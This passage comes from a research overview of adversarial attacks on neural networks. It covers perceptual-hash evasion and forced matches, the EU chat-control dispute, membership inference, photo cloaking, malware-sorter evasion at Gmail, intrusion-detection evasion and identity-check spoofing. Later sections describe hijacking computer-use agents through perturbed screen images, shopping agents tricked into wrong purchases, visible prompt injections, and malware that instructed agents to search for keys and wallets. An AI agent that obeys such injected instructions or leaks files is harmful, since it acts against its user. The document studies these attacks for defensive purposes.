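Struppek and colleagues warn that someone could frame innocent people by sending them pictures altered to force a match. A government could also alter pictures that circulate among its critics and learn from the matches who has saved them. Apple's design would have limited the damage somewhat, because reviewers could decrypt only the pictures that matched. They would have seen the picture a stranger sent, but not the victim's whole library. They would also have seen the victim's own photographs if these matched by accident or if someone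 had tampered with them, for example through a photo-editing app.

The opposite attack hides a picture that is on the list. Struppek and colleagues changed the code of every picture they tried, and could flip more than half of the code's bits with little loss of image quality. Some ordinary edits also changed many bits, so hiding a picture doesn't always require a computed perturbation, which is what the sceptics would expect.

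Older hashes that don't use neural networks have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested five of them with a black-box attack that could only submit pictures and read the resulting codes. More than 99.9% of the images escaped detection with their content preserved. An operator could accept more distant codes as matches, but Jain and colleagues estimate that a threshold wide enough to hinder the attack would probably flag more than a billion images a day. Adding the altered copies to the list would not help much, because the attack produces a different alteration each time.

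*Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about black-box attacks, finding that perceptual hashes resist them if the attacker can make only a realistic number of attempts and may not distort the picture much. The disagreement is partly about where the hash runs. Jain and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts because someone whose own phone computes the hash can try as often as they like, whereas a company can limit attempts on its own server. But even server-side hashing can be attacked with few attempts, according to an example cited in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), security researchers' critique of client-side scanning, which also notes that an alteration that works against one hash often works against others.

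The most widely used perceptual hash, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, dates from 2009 and contains no neural network. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports success rates at or near 100% both for hiding pictures and for forcing matches, using a personal laptop for at most a few minutes. Earlier attacks took hours on many machines and achieved only approximate matches. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use.

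### False matches without an attacker

Two different pictures can also share a code when nobody has altered either. If pictures were spread evenly over the 2⁹⁶ possible values of a 96-bit code, someone would have to hash about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) pictures before two different ones were likely to share a code. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several such pairs after hashing only about 65,000 (2¹⁶) photographs of celebrities' faces, and Apple reproduced their results.

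About 65,000 pictures form 2.1 billion pairs, so roughly one pair in a billion had the same code. If a list contained a million similar portraits, an innocent portrait would have about a one in a thousand chance of matching one of them. Real lists of abuse images don't consist of celebrity portraits, so the true rate could be far lower. But the result makes it hard to accept Apple's assurance that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account is below one in a trillion per year. Requiring several matches greatly reduces the risk if false matches are independent, but helps much less for a portrait photographer with thousands of similar pictures.

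Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also question the European Commission's figure of at most one false match in 50 billion for PhotoDNA. They traced it to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, but found no explanation there of how he arrived at it.

Supporters of scanning can cite the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response*, which says critics wrongly predicted that PhotoDNA would produce a huge number of false matches. This is reasonable evidence that accidental matches have been manageable where companies already scan. It is weaker evidence about deliberate ones, since few people could produce them before researchers worked out how PhotoDNA behaves.

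### What the code reveals

A hash reveals some information about the picture it came from, although supporters often describe hashing as a way to compare pictures without revealing them. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to guess, from a hash's 96 bits alone, which of 1,000 kinds of object a picture contained. It was right 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. A snooper would learn very little from one hash, but could get a fair idea of what a phone's owner photographs from thousands of them.

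Later attacks recover part of the picture itself. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reconstructs approximate images from the codes of NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ. Deryck and colleagues recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA codes, although PhotoDNA's designer had called them irreversible. Removal tools let people submit the code of an intimate picture so that platforms can block the picture without anyone sending it to them. Companies that store these codes should therefore protect them like private photographs.

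### Making a hash harder to fool

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, strengthened existing neural hashes without retraining them. Before a platform publishes a picture, their method adds a small perturbation that makes later copies easier to recognise. When somebody uploads a picture, the system compares it with the published one many times, adding random noise to both each time, and takes the majority result. Across eight hashes, the average success rate of white-box evasion fell from 98.6% to 11.8%, and that of black-box evasion from 20.6% to 1.3%. The attackers knew about the defence, which makes the result more convincing.

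The method suits copyrighted pictures better than abuse images, because a platform can alter a film company's picture before publishing it but can't alter an abuse image before it starts circulating. Sun and colleagues tested attempts to hide a picture but not attempts to force a match.

Their method has a mathematical guarantee, but a very limited one. It covers any change whose length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is below about 0.3. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by a fifth of a brightness step would reach that limit. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues instead train a new hash so that they can prove how much change it withstands, but this does not improve the hashes that companies already use.

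### The European dispute over scanning

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse that opponents call "chat control". Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the law would have let authorities order messaging services to scan users' messages, even those with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can read. Since the service can't read such messages in transit, they would have to be scanned on the phone. More than 500 scientists objected in September 2025, in a letter quoted in the campaigner Patrick Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*. They argued that current detectors make too many errors for use on hundreds of millions of people and that attackers can evade all of them. On 30 October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed dropping the compulsory orders.

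The dispute then moved to voluntary scanning. The EU's temporary permission for it expired on 3 April 2026. Child-protection groups warned in IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) that services would lose the legal clarity they needed to detect and report abuse. In July lawmakers restored the permission until 3 April 2028, but this time excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. According to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, the exclusion also covers scanning on the device before encryption.

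The report in bluewin also says that a person must confirm every suspected case before a company passes it to the authorities. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* disagrees, saying the rules expressly require confirmation mainly for pictures that nobody has identified before and for suspected grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. If Kosmo is right, this gap matters for forced matches, which software would treat as known images. A company that skipped the human check could report an innocent person over a harmless picture, such as one of a dog.

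The negotiators haven't agreed on permanent rules yet. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the European Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific users and only with a judge's permission. This would also protect people against forced matches, since nobody would scan the phones of people who aren't under suspicion. But at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

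Hash matching can't find new images because they are not on any list, so companies would need a classifier. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* cites German research classifiers that flagged 5% to 7% of harmless material. Those were experimental systems for evidence that police had already seized. At the lower rate, a service that scanned ten million harmless pictures would flag 500,000, even without an attack.

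The exclusion of encrypted messages is in doubt again. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that Ireland, which now chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on users' devices. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thought it far from certain that they would.

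### Whether robust training reveals whose data a network learned from

An attacker can trick an agent into sending files it currently has access to, but a network can also reveal something about the data it was trained on. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) defines membership inference as guessing whether a particular input was in a network's training data. If a clinic trained a network only on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the training data also learns that he has HIV. Such guesses are possible because networks tend to perform better on examples they were trained on.

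In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that training models to resist adversarial examples made it easier to infer whether a given example was in their training data. This held for all six defences they tested, compared with ordinary training. They used the standard inference method, which uses the model's confidence on the unaltered input, and two new methods that exploit the structure of robust models.

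A simple calculation explains how this can happen. Suppose half of the records an attacker considers were in the training data, and he guesses "member" whenever the network classifies a record correctly. His guesses are right in this share of cases:

½ + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2

Suppose an attacker guesses that an example was in the training data whenever the network classifies it correctly. If an ordinary network has 99% accuracy on its training data and 90% on new data, the attacker is right 54.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adversarial training also teaches the network to classify perturbed versions of each training example correctly, and this robustness often carries over poorly to new examples. If the network withstands an attack on 95% of its training examples but only 50% of new ones, an attacker who checks whether it withstands the attack is right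 72.5% of the time. Song, Shokri and Mittal found that the leak was related to how well robustness carried over to new data, the size of the perturbations used in training, and the capacity of the model.

Even 72.5% accuracy would reveal little about most people. If only one candidate in 1,000 was in the training data, the same test would flag about 500 outsiders for every member. But an average can hide a few people who are at much greater risk. Song and Mittal warned in 2020 that earlier tests might severely underestimate the leak, partly because they reported only averages. They proposed a risk score for each record, which lets an attacker pick out the most exposed records and identify them as training data with high confidence. They also found existing defences against membership inference less effective than their developers had reported. A hospital that makes a network more robust should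 therefore measure how this affects individual patients' privacy, especially for those with unusual records.

Membership inference requires an attacker to already have a record to test. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers can sometimes extract training data without such a record, by using unusual inputs that make language models repeat passages of their training text. These inputs need not be small changes to ordinary ones. The privacy risk is greatest when the training text includes private messages or personal details that are hard to find elsewhere.

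### Altering one's own photographs

Perturbations can also protect people against networks they never agreed to. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes how people can resist surveillance by altering the data that feeds it. For example, they can wear patterned glasses that fool face recognition, or change the photographs a company will use to train its recogniser.

Fawkes, a free program that Shan and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses perturbations to protect people from facial recognition. A user runs it on her photographs before posting them, and it adds a perturbation, called a cloak, that people hardly notice. If a company trains a recogniser on the cloaked photographs, the recogniser learns a false version of her face. It should then fail to identify her in a later photograph that has no cloak, such as a picture from a street camera.

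Cloaking has little downside for the user, whose friends can still recognise her. *FoggySight* (2020) presents a similar scheme that deliberately protects only against automated face search, so that people can keep using their photographs. The protection can be strong. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), the researchers altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, within a budget of 8/255. A network trained on the altered photographs recognised those people only 8% of the time, about half the rate with an earlier method.

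The 2026 attacks of Zhang and colleagues usually kept AI assistants from naming the public figure in a photograph. They are more recent but weaker evidence for cloaking, because they targeted general assistants rather than specialised recognisers. The test also measured recognition of the altered photographs themselves, whereas Fawkes has to make a recogniser fail on later, unaltered photographs.

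Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that tools such as Fawkes give a false sense of security. By then, people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. A user has to perturb a photograph before posting it, and can't change the perturbation in any copy a company has already made. The company can later train a new recogniser specifically against Fawkes, or keep the photographs and wait for computer vision to improve. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, and found that waiting was enough to undo the protection.

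Users can improve the cloaks on photographs they post in future, but not on those a company has already collected. If the company develops a recogniser that defeats the old cloak, all of those photographs are exposed. The cloak therefore has to work for as long as the face remains recognisable, which is much longer than ten years. If a new recogniser had a 20% chance of defeating an old cloak each year, the cloak would have a 67% chance of failing within five years and an 89% chance within ten.

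Cloaking is most useful to someone who needs to avoid recognition for a short time, such as a witness in a trial that will end within months. Its protection also depends on what else is online, because older photographs and pictures posted by friends are not cloaked. A person who posts more photographs because she trusts the program could become easier to find than if she had never installed it.

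### Impostors and people who want to be left alone

Cloaks and some forms of impersonation both work because a small change to a picture can move its embedding a long way. A recogniser without this weakness would be harder for impostors to fool at an identity check, but also harder for ordinary people to avoid. *Data Leverage* (2020), which examines how the public can put pressure on technology companies, warns that progress in research on adversarial attacks and defences could reduce the power people gain from altering their data.

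A moderately robust recogniser could stop impostors and still leave people a way to avoid recognition, because impersonation is harder. Suppose a recogniser treats two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are less than 1 unit apart, and the embeddings of two different people are typically 4 units apart. A person avoiding recognition has to move her embedding by at least 1 unit, while an impostor has to move his by more than 3, and in the right direction. If the largest perturbation that people would overlook moves an embedding by 4 units, both can succeed. If better training reduces this to 2 units, only the person avoiding recognition can succeed. Below 1 unit, both fail. However, the owner of a face-search engine has no reason to settle for moderate robustness, since every cloaked face the engine misses counts as an error.

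The two kinds of recogniser usually belong to different operators. A bank confirms a customer's claimed identity with her knowledge, while a face-search company or a police camera identifies people who may not know about it. Lawmakers could therefore require robustness in the first case and limit the use of recognition in the second. The biometrics entry in the EU's AI Act instead applies the robustness duty to remote identification but not to identity checks like the bank's. There is a good reason to make police systems robust, because an attacker could otherwise get an innocent person arrested by making her face match a suspect's, but the same robustness would defeat a cloak.

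People who want to stay out of face-search engines would then have to rely on legal limits on who may collect and search photographs. These limits protect people only to the extent that they are enforced, and a company abroad may ignore them. But a law, unlike a cloak, can be changed after the photographs are online, and it can require a company to delete them.

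## Whether perturbations get attackers past security systems

A criminal who emails malware wants a neural network to overlook the file, much as a person who cloaks her photographs wants one to overlook her face. Neural networks now help sort email attachments, monitor companies' computer networks, check customers' identities and operate computers for their users. In all of these jobs, an attacker can benefit from a neural network's error without having to persuade a person. How much a perturbation helps the attacker depends on what he knows about the neural network, how much of its input he controls, and whether he can see the result.

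### The file sorter in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google, examines how Gmail scans attachments. Thorough scanning is too slow to use on every file, so Gmail works in stages. It first compares each file with patterns of known malware. It then identifies the file's type and passes the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDF documents or one for Windows programs. A small neural network called Magika helps identify the type. It reads 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of the file, and assigns the file to one of 113 types.

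Magika sorts files by type and doesn't check whether they are dangerous. But if it misclassifies a malicious PDF, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs and may let it through. An attacker who can cause this error avoids the much harder task of evading the PDF scanner.

Google had published Magika, and Gmail used a version with the same internal values, so anyone could prepare a white-box attack. Nasr and colleagues first tested 1,130 files without requiring that the altered files still open. Changing five bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases. When they required files in seven common formats to remain valid, they had to change 13 bytes to reach the same success rate. With no limit on the number of bytes changed, the attack always succeeded. Thirteen bytes are almost 1% of what Magika reads, even when the file is several megabytes long.

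The 90% figure is the share of files that Magika sorted wrongly, and is only weak evidence of how often malware would reach an inbox. Nasr and colleagues report a single successful test against Gmail as a whole, in which a malicious PDF reached a second account of their own. They had Gmail's permission and chose a sample that popular antivirus programs did not detect. They also had to change the file's name, because Gmail uses names for some of its sorting. A file without its usual extension may not open on every computer, and its recipient may be less willing to try opening it.

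Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of how hard the attack is. This is because malware authors can freely rewrite their programs, as Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out.

Magika's developers had never claimed it could resist attacks. They listed this as a limitation and wrote that they looked forward to seeing adversarial examples from others. Gmail adopted Magika because it was more accurate than the older, rule-based tools. According to Google, it improved file identification by 12% and let Gmail send 11% more files to specialised AI scanners for documents. It probably made users safer against ordinary malware. But for some file types, Gmail's security now depended on a component that nobody had designed to withstand an attacker. Nasr and colleagues think many other security systems have the same weakness. To find it, a company would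 have to examine every network that influences where a file goes, including those that make no security decisions.

The case is also an exception to the sceptics' rule that attackers have easier routes. Hiding malware from a specialised scanner is usually laborious, and Nasr and colleagues argue that misleading the sorter is simpler. They don't claim criminals had discovered this, and they agree with the sceptics that real attackers have very rarely used gradients.

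### A defence that uses a secret key

Google's simplest option was to leave the public version of Magika as it was and use a retrained one in Gmail. This reduced the success rate of a ten-byte perturbation computed on one stand-in network to 35%. But an attacker can train several stand-ins and look for changes that mislead all of them at once, which brought the success rate back almost to the white-box level.

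When Nasr and colleagues used adversarial training to help the network withstand changes of ten bytes, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%. Training against 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%, which is unacceptable in a service with so many users. Changes larger than those used in training still succeeded nearly every time.

Nasr and colleagues chose a defence that scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes at least ten. Without the key, an attacker can't predict how a change to the file will alter the network's input. Even when the simulated attacker had 512 substitute networks, each trained with a different key, changing 50 bytes succeeded in only 20% of cases. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. More rounds would hide patterns in the bytes better, but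 they would also turn similar files into completely different inputs, which would reduce the network's accuracy.

Google has since built the defence into Gmail. It protects against attackers who have studied the public version, but someone who obtained the key could attack as before, and changing many bytes, even at random, can sometimes mislead the network. An attacker can also send test files to his own account, as the researchers did. The researchers aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system. That is realistic for an email service, where each additional obstacle makes some attacks unprofitable, but it would be too low a goal if a single malicious file could cause a catastrophe.

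### Why network traffic is harder to disguise

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic on an organisation's computer network and alerts staff to signs of an attack. Many researchers have computed perturbations that fool such systems in the laboratory. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that these perturbations have little use outside the laboratory, and draws on similar doubts from Apruzzese, Merzouk and others.

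One reason is that the attacker gets no feedback. Someone who emails a file to himself can see whether it arrives, but an intrusion detector sends its alerts only to the people who run it. An intruder who could read those alerts would already control enough of the system to find a way past the detector by trial and error. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that the organisation would then have a bigger problem than adversarial examples.

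The attacker also has no direct access to the neural network's input. The detector's software first reduces each connection to a list of numbers, such as its duration, the number of packets (the small units in which computers send data) and the length of the longest packet. An outsider doesn't know which numbers the detector uses, and even if he did, he could change them only by altering his traffic.

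Many of the numbers cannot change freely, either. A value that can only be 0 or 1 can't change slightly, and a packet can't have a negative length. Some values describe the replies of the computer under attack, which the attacker doesn't control. Others depend on each other, so an attacker can't, for example, make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. An image is much easier to perturb, since an attacker can change each pixel a little without changing the others.

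To succeed, an attack's altered traffic must still reach its target and cause harm there. The receiving computer discards packets with faulty headers, and changing a packet's contents can destroy the malicious command. According to a survey by He and colleagues that elShehaby and Matrawy cite, published attacks generally lack a thorough test of whether the altered traffic is still harmful. An attack may therefore count as a success in such a study even if it made the traffic harmless and the detector was right to let it pass.

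elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed research published since 2022 and found three attacks that come close to being practical. In one, the attacker adds random bytes to packets, which requires no knowledge of the detector but can also make the traffic easier to detect. In another, he infers the detector's reactions from signs such as response times. These signs also vary for unrelated reasons, and the long observation increases the risk that somebody notices him. Debicha and colleagues had their attacker train a stand-in network, but assumed that he had half of the target's training data. elShehaby and Matrawy still consider all three potentially dangerous.

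### Whether retraining stops an attack

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining would make perturbations useless. They built three detectors, retrained them daily on recorded traffic, and gave the attacker complete knowledge of each detector as well as direct control of its input numbers. On the day the attacker computed the perturbations, all three detectors became much less accurate. After one day's retraining, the same method with the previous day's gradients left their accuracy above 90%.

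The Gmail study gives reason for caution about this result. A perturbation computed on yesterday's detector and used against today's is a transfer attack between two versions of a network. Retraining Magika also sharply reduced the success of transfer attacks, until the attacker computed his perturbation on several stand-in networks together. elShehaby and Matrawy's attacker used only one outdated version, so an attacker who had kept copies from several days, or trained his own variants, might do much better. Their experiment also covers only three days of traffic.

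In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, the same two researchers tested about 2,200 combinations of network designs and attacks to find out which detectors are least vulnerable. Networks with fewer layers and fewer input numbers generally resisted attacks better, and one such network did better under attack than deeper networks with adversarial training. The benefit of fewer inputs agrees with the earlier example of a single neuron, where a chosen perturbation of a photograph had up to 388 times as much effect as random noise. By the same calculation, the limit is about 11 times for the 123 input numbers in their largest detector and about 3.5 times for the 12 in their smallest.

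However, reducing the number of inputs can make a network miss more ordinary attacks. In tests without perturbations, the simplest network caught 99.9% of malicious connections with 30 input numbers but only 94.7% with 12. A company that used 12 inputs to defend against perturbations would miss about one in 19 ordinary attacks. Some of the networks with 12 inputs were also easier to mislead than those with 30, probably because any change then affects a number that matters.

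The argument that perturbations are impractical is most convincing for a detector that an organisation built and keeps private. It is weaker for a product anyone can buy, since an attacker can study his own copy. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that each customer sets up the product differently. This makes the attack harder, but an attacker might compensate for the differences by using several stand-ins, as with Magika.

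### Faces and voices at identity checks

Attackers have more control over the network's input at an identity check, where they can choose what to wear, say or hold up to a camera. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues computed a colourful pattern, printed it on glasses frames and had volunteers wear them. A face recogniser the researchers had trained identified one man wearing the glasses as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of his pictures. This showed that a perturbation can survive printing and photography. But the researchers knew the recogniser's internal values and took the pictures indoors under favourable conditions, and a guard would have noticed that the man wore strange glasses and did not look like Jovovich.

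Online identity checks usually take place without a guard. One network compares the customer's face with the photograph on a passport or in a database, and another checks for signs that the camera is filming a picture, a mask or a screen instead of a live person. To pass the comparison, someone who already has photographs of the victim needs a convincing video and a way to submit it, but doesn't need a perturbation.

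According to a 2021 report in the South China Morning Post, the two men behind the Chinese tax fraud in MITRE's catalogue bought high-quality photographs of faces and the matching personal data. They used software to make the faces blink, nod and open their mouths. Specially prepared phones then sent these videos to the tax authority's face check in place of the camera's picture. The men used a shell company to issue false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million).

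The report describes video substitution and does not mention perturbations. Even a recogniser that resisted every perturbation would have accepted the videos, because they showed the right faces. The system failed because it accepted any video the phone sent as footage from the phone's camera. A fix would have to verify that the video comes from a real camera, or require people to register in person, as Raff and colleagues recommend.

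In a more recent case from MITRE's catalogue, a red team from iProov, which sells identity checks, got through the identity checks of mobile apps using face-swapping software and a virtual camera, a program that passes off a video as camera footage. iProov has a commercial interest in showing that other checks are weak, but its method closely resembles the one the tax fraudsters used.

Perturbations may be more useful for hiding signs that something is fake. In 2023, Kassis and Hengartner, of the University of Waterloo, tested this on voice authentication by cloning voices and then removing features that detectors use to recognise synthetic speech. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, a single four-second attempt succeeded 10% of the time, and repeated attempts within 30 seconds succeeded more than 40% of the time. Against some less sophisticated systems, the success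 rate reached 99% within six attempts. Attackers don't always need to alter the cloned voice, however. In the same year, the journalist Joseph Cox got through the voice check on his own bank account with an ordinary AI-generated copy of his voice.

As detectors of synthetic faces and voices improve, criminals will have more reason to alter their fakes to get past them. Verifying the camera would also help against altered fakes, since they still have to enter the system. Telephone banking has no equivalent protection, because a bank can't tell whether a voice on the line came from a person or a loudspeaker.

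### How a picture on the screen becomes an action

An agent that operates a computer repeats the same few steps. It takes a screenshot, and software marks the buttons and text fields on it. A vision-language model receives the marked screenshot and the user's request, and produces text containing a command, such as to click a certain button, which another program carries out. Anything in the screenshot that changes the model's text can therefore change what the computer does. An attacker needs no access to the computer as long as their image appears on its screen, perhaps in an advertisement or a social media post.

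In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) perturbed pictures so that an agent would output a short program of the attacker's choice. They used two programs, one that overloaded the computer's memory and one that opened a pornographic website. The agent used Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model, in a Windows test environment. The perturbed picture filled about a seventh of the screen, either in the middle of the desktop background or in a post on the social network Bluesky. An attack counted as successful only if the output matched the program exactly.

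Pictures computed for a single task and screenshot always worked on that combination but never on a different screenshot. The researchers then computed each picture for 12 tasks and 12 screenshots together and tested it on 12 new tasks and 12 new screenshots. The attack succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely next word, and 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the program and the setting, when it chose words at random according to their probabilities. The 100% rate is closer to realistic use, because the agent often failed to reach a website when it chose words at random.

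The attack was less reliable when other parts of the agent changed. With different software for marking the screen, the success rate fell to between 40% and 98%, even when the model always chose the most likely word. In another test, the user asked for a summary of the latest posts on Bluesky, so the agent had to open a browser and find the site before it reached the picture. On new screenshots, the attack succeeded in 67% of cases for the program that filled the memory and 42% for the one that opened the website.

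The most important limit is that the attacker needs the internal values of the model he wants to hijack. The researchers computed one picture that worked on three versions of Llama 3.2, but it failed on a fourth version that they had left out of the calculation. An attack that doesn't carry over within one family of models is unlikely to work on a commercial model whose internal values are secret. Liu and Lao's attempts to make models output a chosen phrase almost always failed, which supports this conclusion.

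Aichberger and colleagues reply that even a very low success rate could be enough for an attacker. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. But a test with several hundred trials can't distinguish one in a million from zero, so nobody knows whether the attack would reach even that rate on other models. The danger is more concrete if many people use agents built on the same open model.

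### How a product photograph changes a purchase

It is easier for an attacker to make an agent choose wrongly between actions it might take anyway. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) created 200 simulated shopping pages in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with an expensive and a cheap product. The user told the agent to buy the cheapest. The attacker altered only the expensive product's photograph, by at most 8/255, and left the price on the page unchanged.

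When the photograph was perturbed, two agents built on open models bought the expensive product in 82% and 79% of cases, compared with 4% with the original photograph. Random noise of the same size raised the rate only to 7%. The perturbation was designed to make a click on the expensive product more likely and to move the photograph's embedding towards those of 500 cheap products. Perturbations designed for only one of these effects caused a wrong purchase in fewer than half of the cases.

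Qian and Kang also read the agents' explanations in some of the successful attacks. In 45% of these, the agent mentioned the high price but still described the product as basic or good value. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it gave the product a neighbouring product's price. Qian and Kang point out that a model's explanation doesn't necessarily describe how it reached its answer, but the examples suggest that an agent can read a price correctly and still make the wrong purchase.

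The perturbations also worked on models that the attacker couldn't inspect, though less often. GPT-4o chose the expensive product in 41% of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 35%. These models date from 2024, and each only had to pick a place to click on a single screenshot whose layout the attacker knew in advance. A real seller doesn't know which products will appear next to his or how large his photograph will be, so the rates in a real shop could be considerably lower.

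### Instructions that anyone can read

An attacker can also write out what he wants the agent to do, without computing a perturbation. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tests this with 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking, the BBC, Messenger and an email service. Each page contains a visible malicious instruction, for example to perform an unauthorised action or pass on private data. The attacker knows nothing about the user or the agent's design.

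On some platforms, agents that work only in a browser followed the instruction in up to 100% of cases, and agents with access to the whole computer did so in up to 51%. These are the highest rates for any platform, so they don't measure how vulnerable the agents were on average. It made little difference whether the agent encountered the instruction early or late in its task, and the existing defences helped only a little. Some agents completed only part of the malicious task, which can still be harmful if that part involved copying a private file.

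Qian and Kang's results seem to contradict this, because their computed perturbations worked better than readable text. The perturbation led one agent to buy the expensive product in 82% of cases, compared with 45% for a pop-up and 32% for a "Best Deal" label on the photograph. But "Best Deal" is only an advertisement, whereas the texts in *VPI-Bench* contain instructions for the agent. The two studies also used different agents and tasks, so they don't show which method is more effective in general.

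Readable instructions are easier to make than invisible perturbations. They require no graphics card, stand-in network or knowledge of the model, and an attacker can rewrite one in seconds if it fails. But they are also easier to notice. A user watching the screen may see a message telling the agent to send out files, and a shopping platform can search product photographs for suspicious text. If the user isn't watching, a perturbation has little advantage. A dishonest seller has more reason to use one, because the photograph has to stay online for weeks and pass the platform's checks.

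Real attackers have used readable instructions. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers that told AI tools to review the papers favourably. The instructions were in plain English but concealed from human readers, for instance by being printed in white. A month later, criminals distributed tampered versions of Nx, a popular programming tool, that gave AI agents on victims' computers ordinary written instructions to search for keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The criminals' code was already running on those computers, so the instructions helped them search but did not give them access.

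There is no public case of a criminal hijacking an AI agent with a computed perturbation. Victims may have missed some, but the simpler explanation is that attackers don't need perturbations while agents still obey attackers' written instructions. If developers teach agents to ignore those instructions, perturbations will become more attractive, particularly those that only make the agent misperceive its input.

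### What checking before acting achieved

Qian and Kang tested several defences on one of their shopping agents. The most effective was a separate check before each purchase that compares the agent's choice with the user's conditions. They recommend running this check in a specialised program that doesn't use the agent's model. Robust-CLIP is an image encoder trained to resist perturbations, and AdPO is another robust training method.

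| Defence | Bought the expensive product under attack | Chose correctly without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 94% |
| Blurring the picture | 68% | 92% |
| Robust-CLIP | 58% | 93% |
| AdPO | 53% | 95% |
| Check before acting | 12% | 88% |
| Check and Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

Under attack, the check prevented most of the wrong purchases, or 70 mistakes per 100 purchases, but it added eight mistakes per 100 purchases when there was no attack. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the check is worthwhile only when more than about one purchase in ten is under attack. AdPO stops far fewer attacks, but by the same calculation it would be worthwhile when more than about one purchase in 30 is under attack. That figure is uncertain because AdPO's loss of one percentage point corresponds to only two of the 200 test pages.

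The trade-off is much better if the check's additional errors make the agent stop a purchase rather than complete a wrong one, because confirming an order takes the buyer a few seconds and returning the wrong coffee machine takes an afternoon. A designer can also limit the check to expensive orders, where wrong purchases do the most harm and questions interrupt the user least often.

The check works because the page also shows the price as text, which the perturbed photograph doesn't change. It would be less reliable if the attacker could mislead the program that reads the price, which Qian and Kang mention as a possibility. The check also needs a condition that a program can verify, such as "buy the cheapest". An instruction like "buy a watch that looks elegant" leaves the decision to the network that the attacker has misled.

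Aichberger and colleagues propose a different check but have not tested it. A second model would see the user's request and the agent's next action, but not the screen, so no picture could mislead it. It should easily detect that opening a pornographic website has nothing to do with summarising posts. But it could not detect that the agent is about to buy the more expensive of two products, because it wouldn't see the prices. Broad requests would also be hard to check. If a user asks an agent to deal with her email, forwarding a document to a stranger might be what she wants, and only she can say.

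## Whether attacks on cars, drones and robots survive outside the laboratory

Mistakes by cars, drones and robot arms can cause irreversible harm, such as a fatal collision, whereas a shopper can return something her agent bought by mistake. These machines act on camera images within a fraction of a second, which often leaves no time for a person to check. However, an attacker has less control over what a passing car's camera sees than a seller has over an uploaded product photograph. The attacker can alter an object in the street, but the camera sees it from changing distances and angles, in whatever light there is, and the car's software may combine many images before it acts.

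### From a stickered stop sign to cars on the market

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues computed a pattern of black and white stickers, put them on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A classifier classified the sign as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames. The experiment became the standard illustration of the danger to self-driving cars, but the car used was not self-driving, and the researchers knew the classifier's internal values.

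The target also had a simpler task than a car's software. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an object classifier, which only has to name a sign already cropped from the picture. A car must also find the sign in a view of the whole street, for which it uses a different kind of network called a detector. According to *From bits to atoms* (2026), later researchers attacked detectors too and caused them to miss stop signs.

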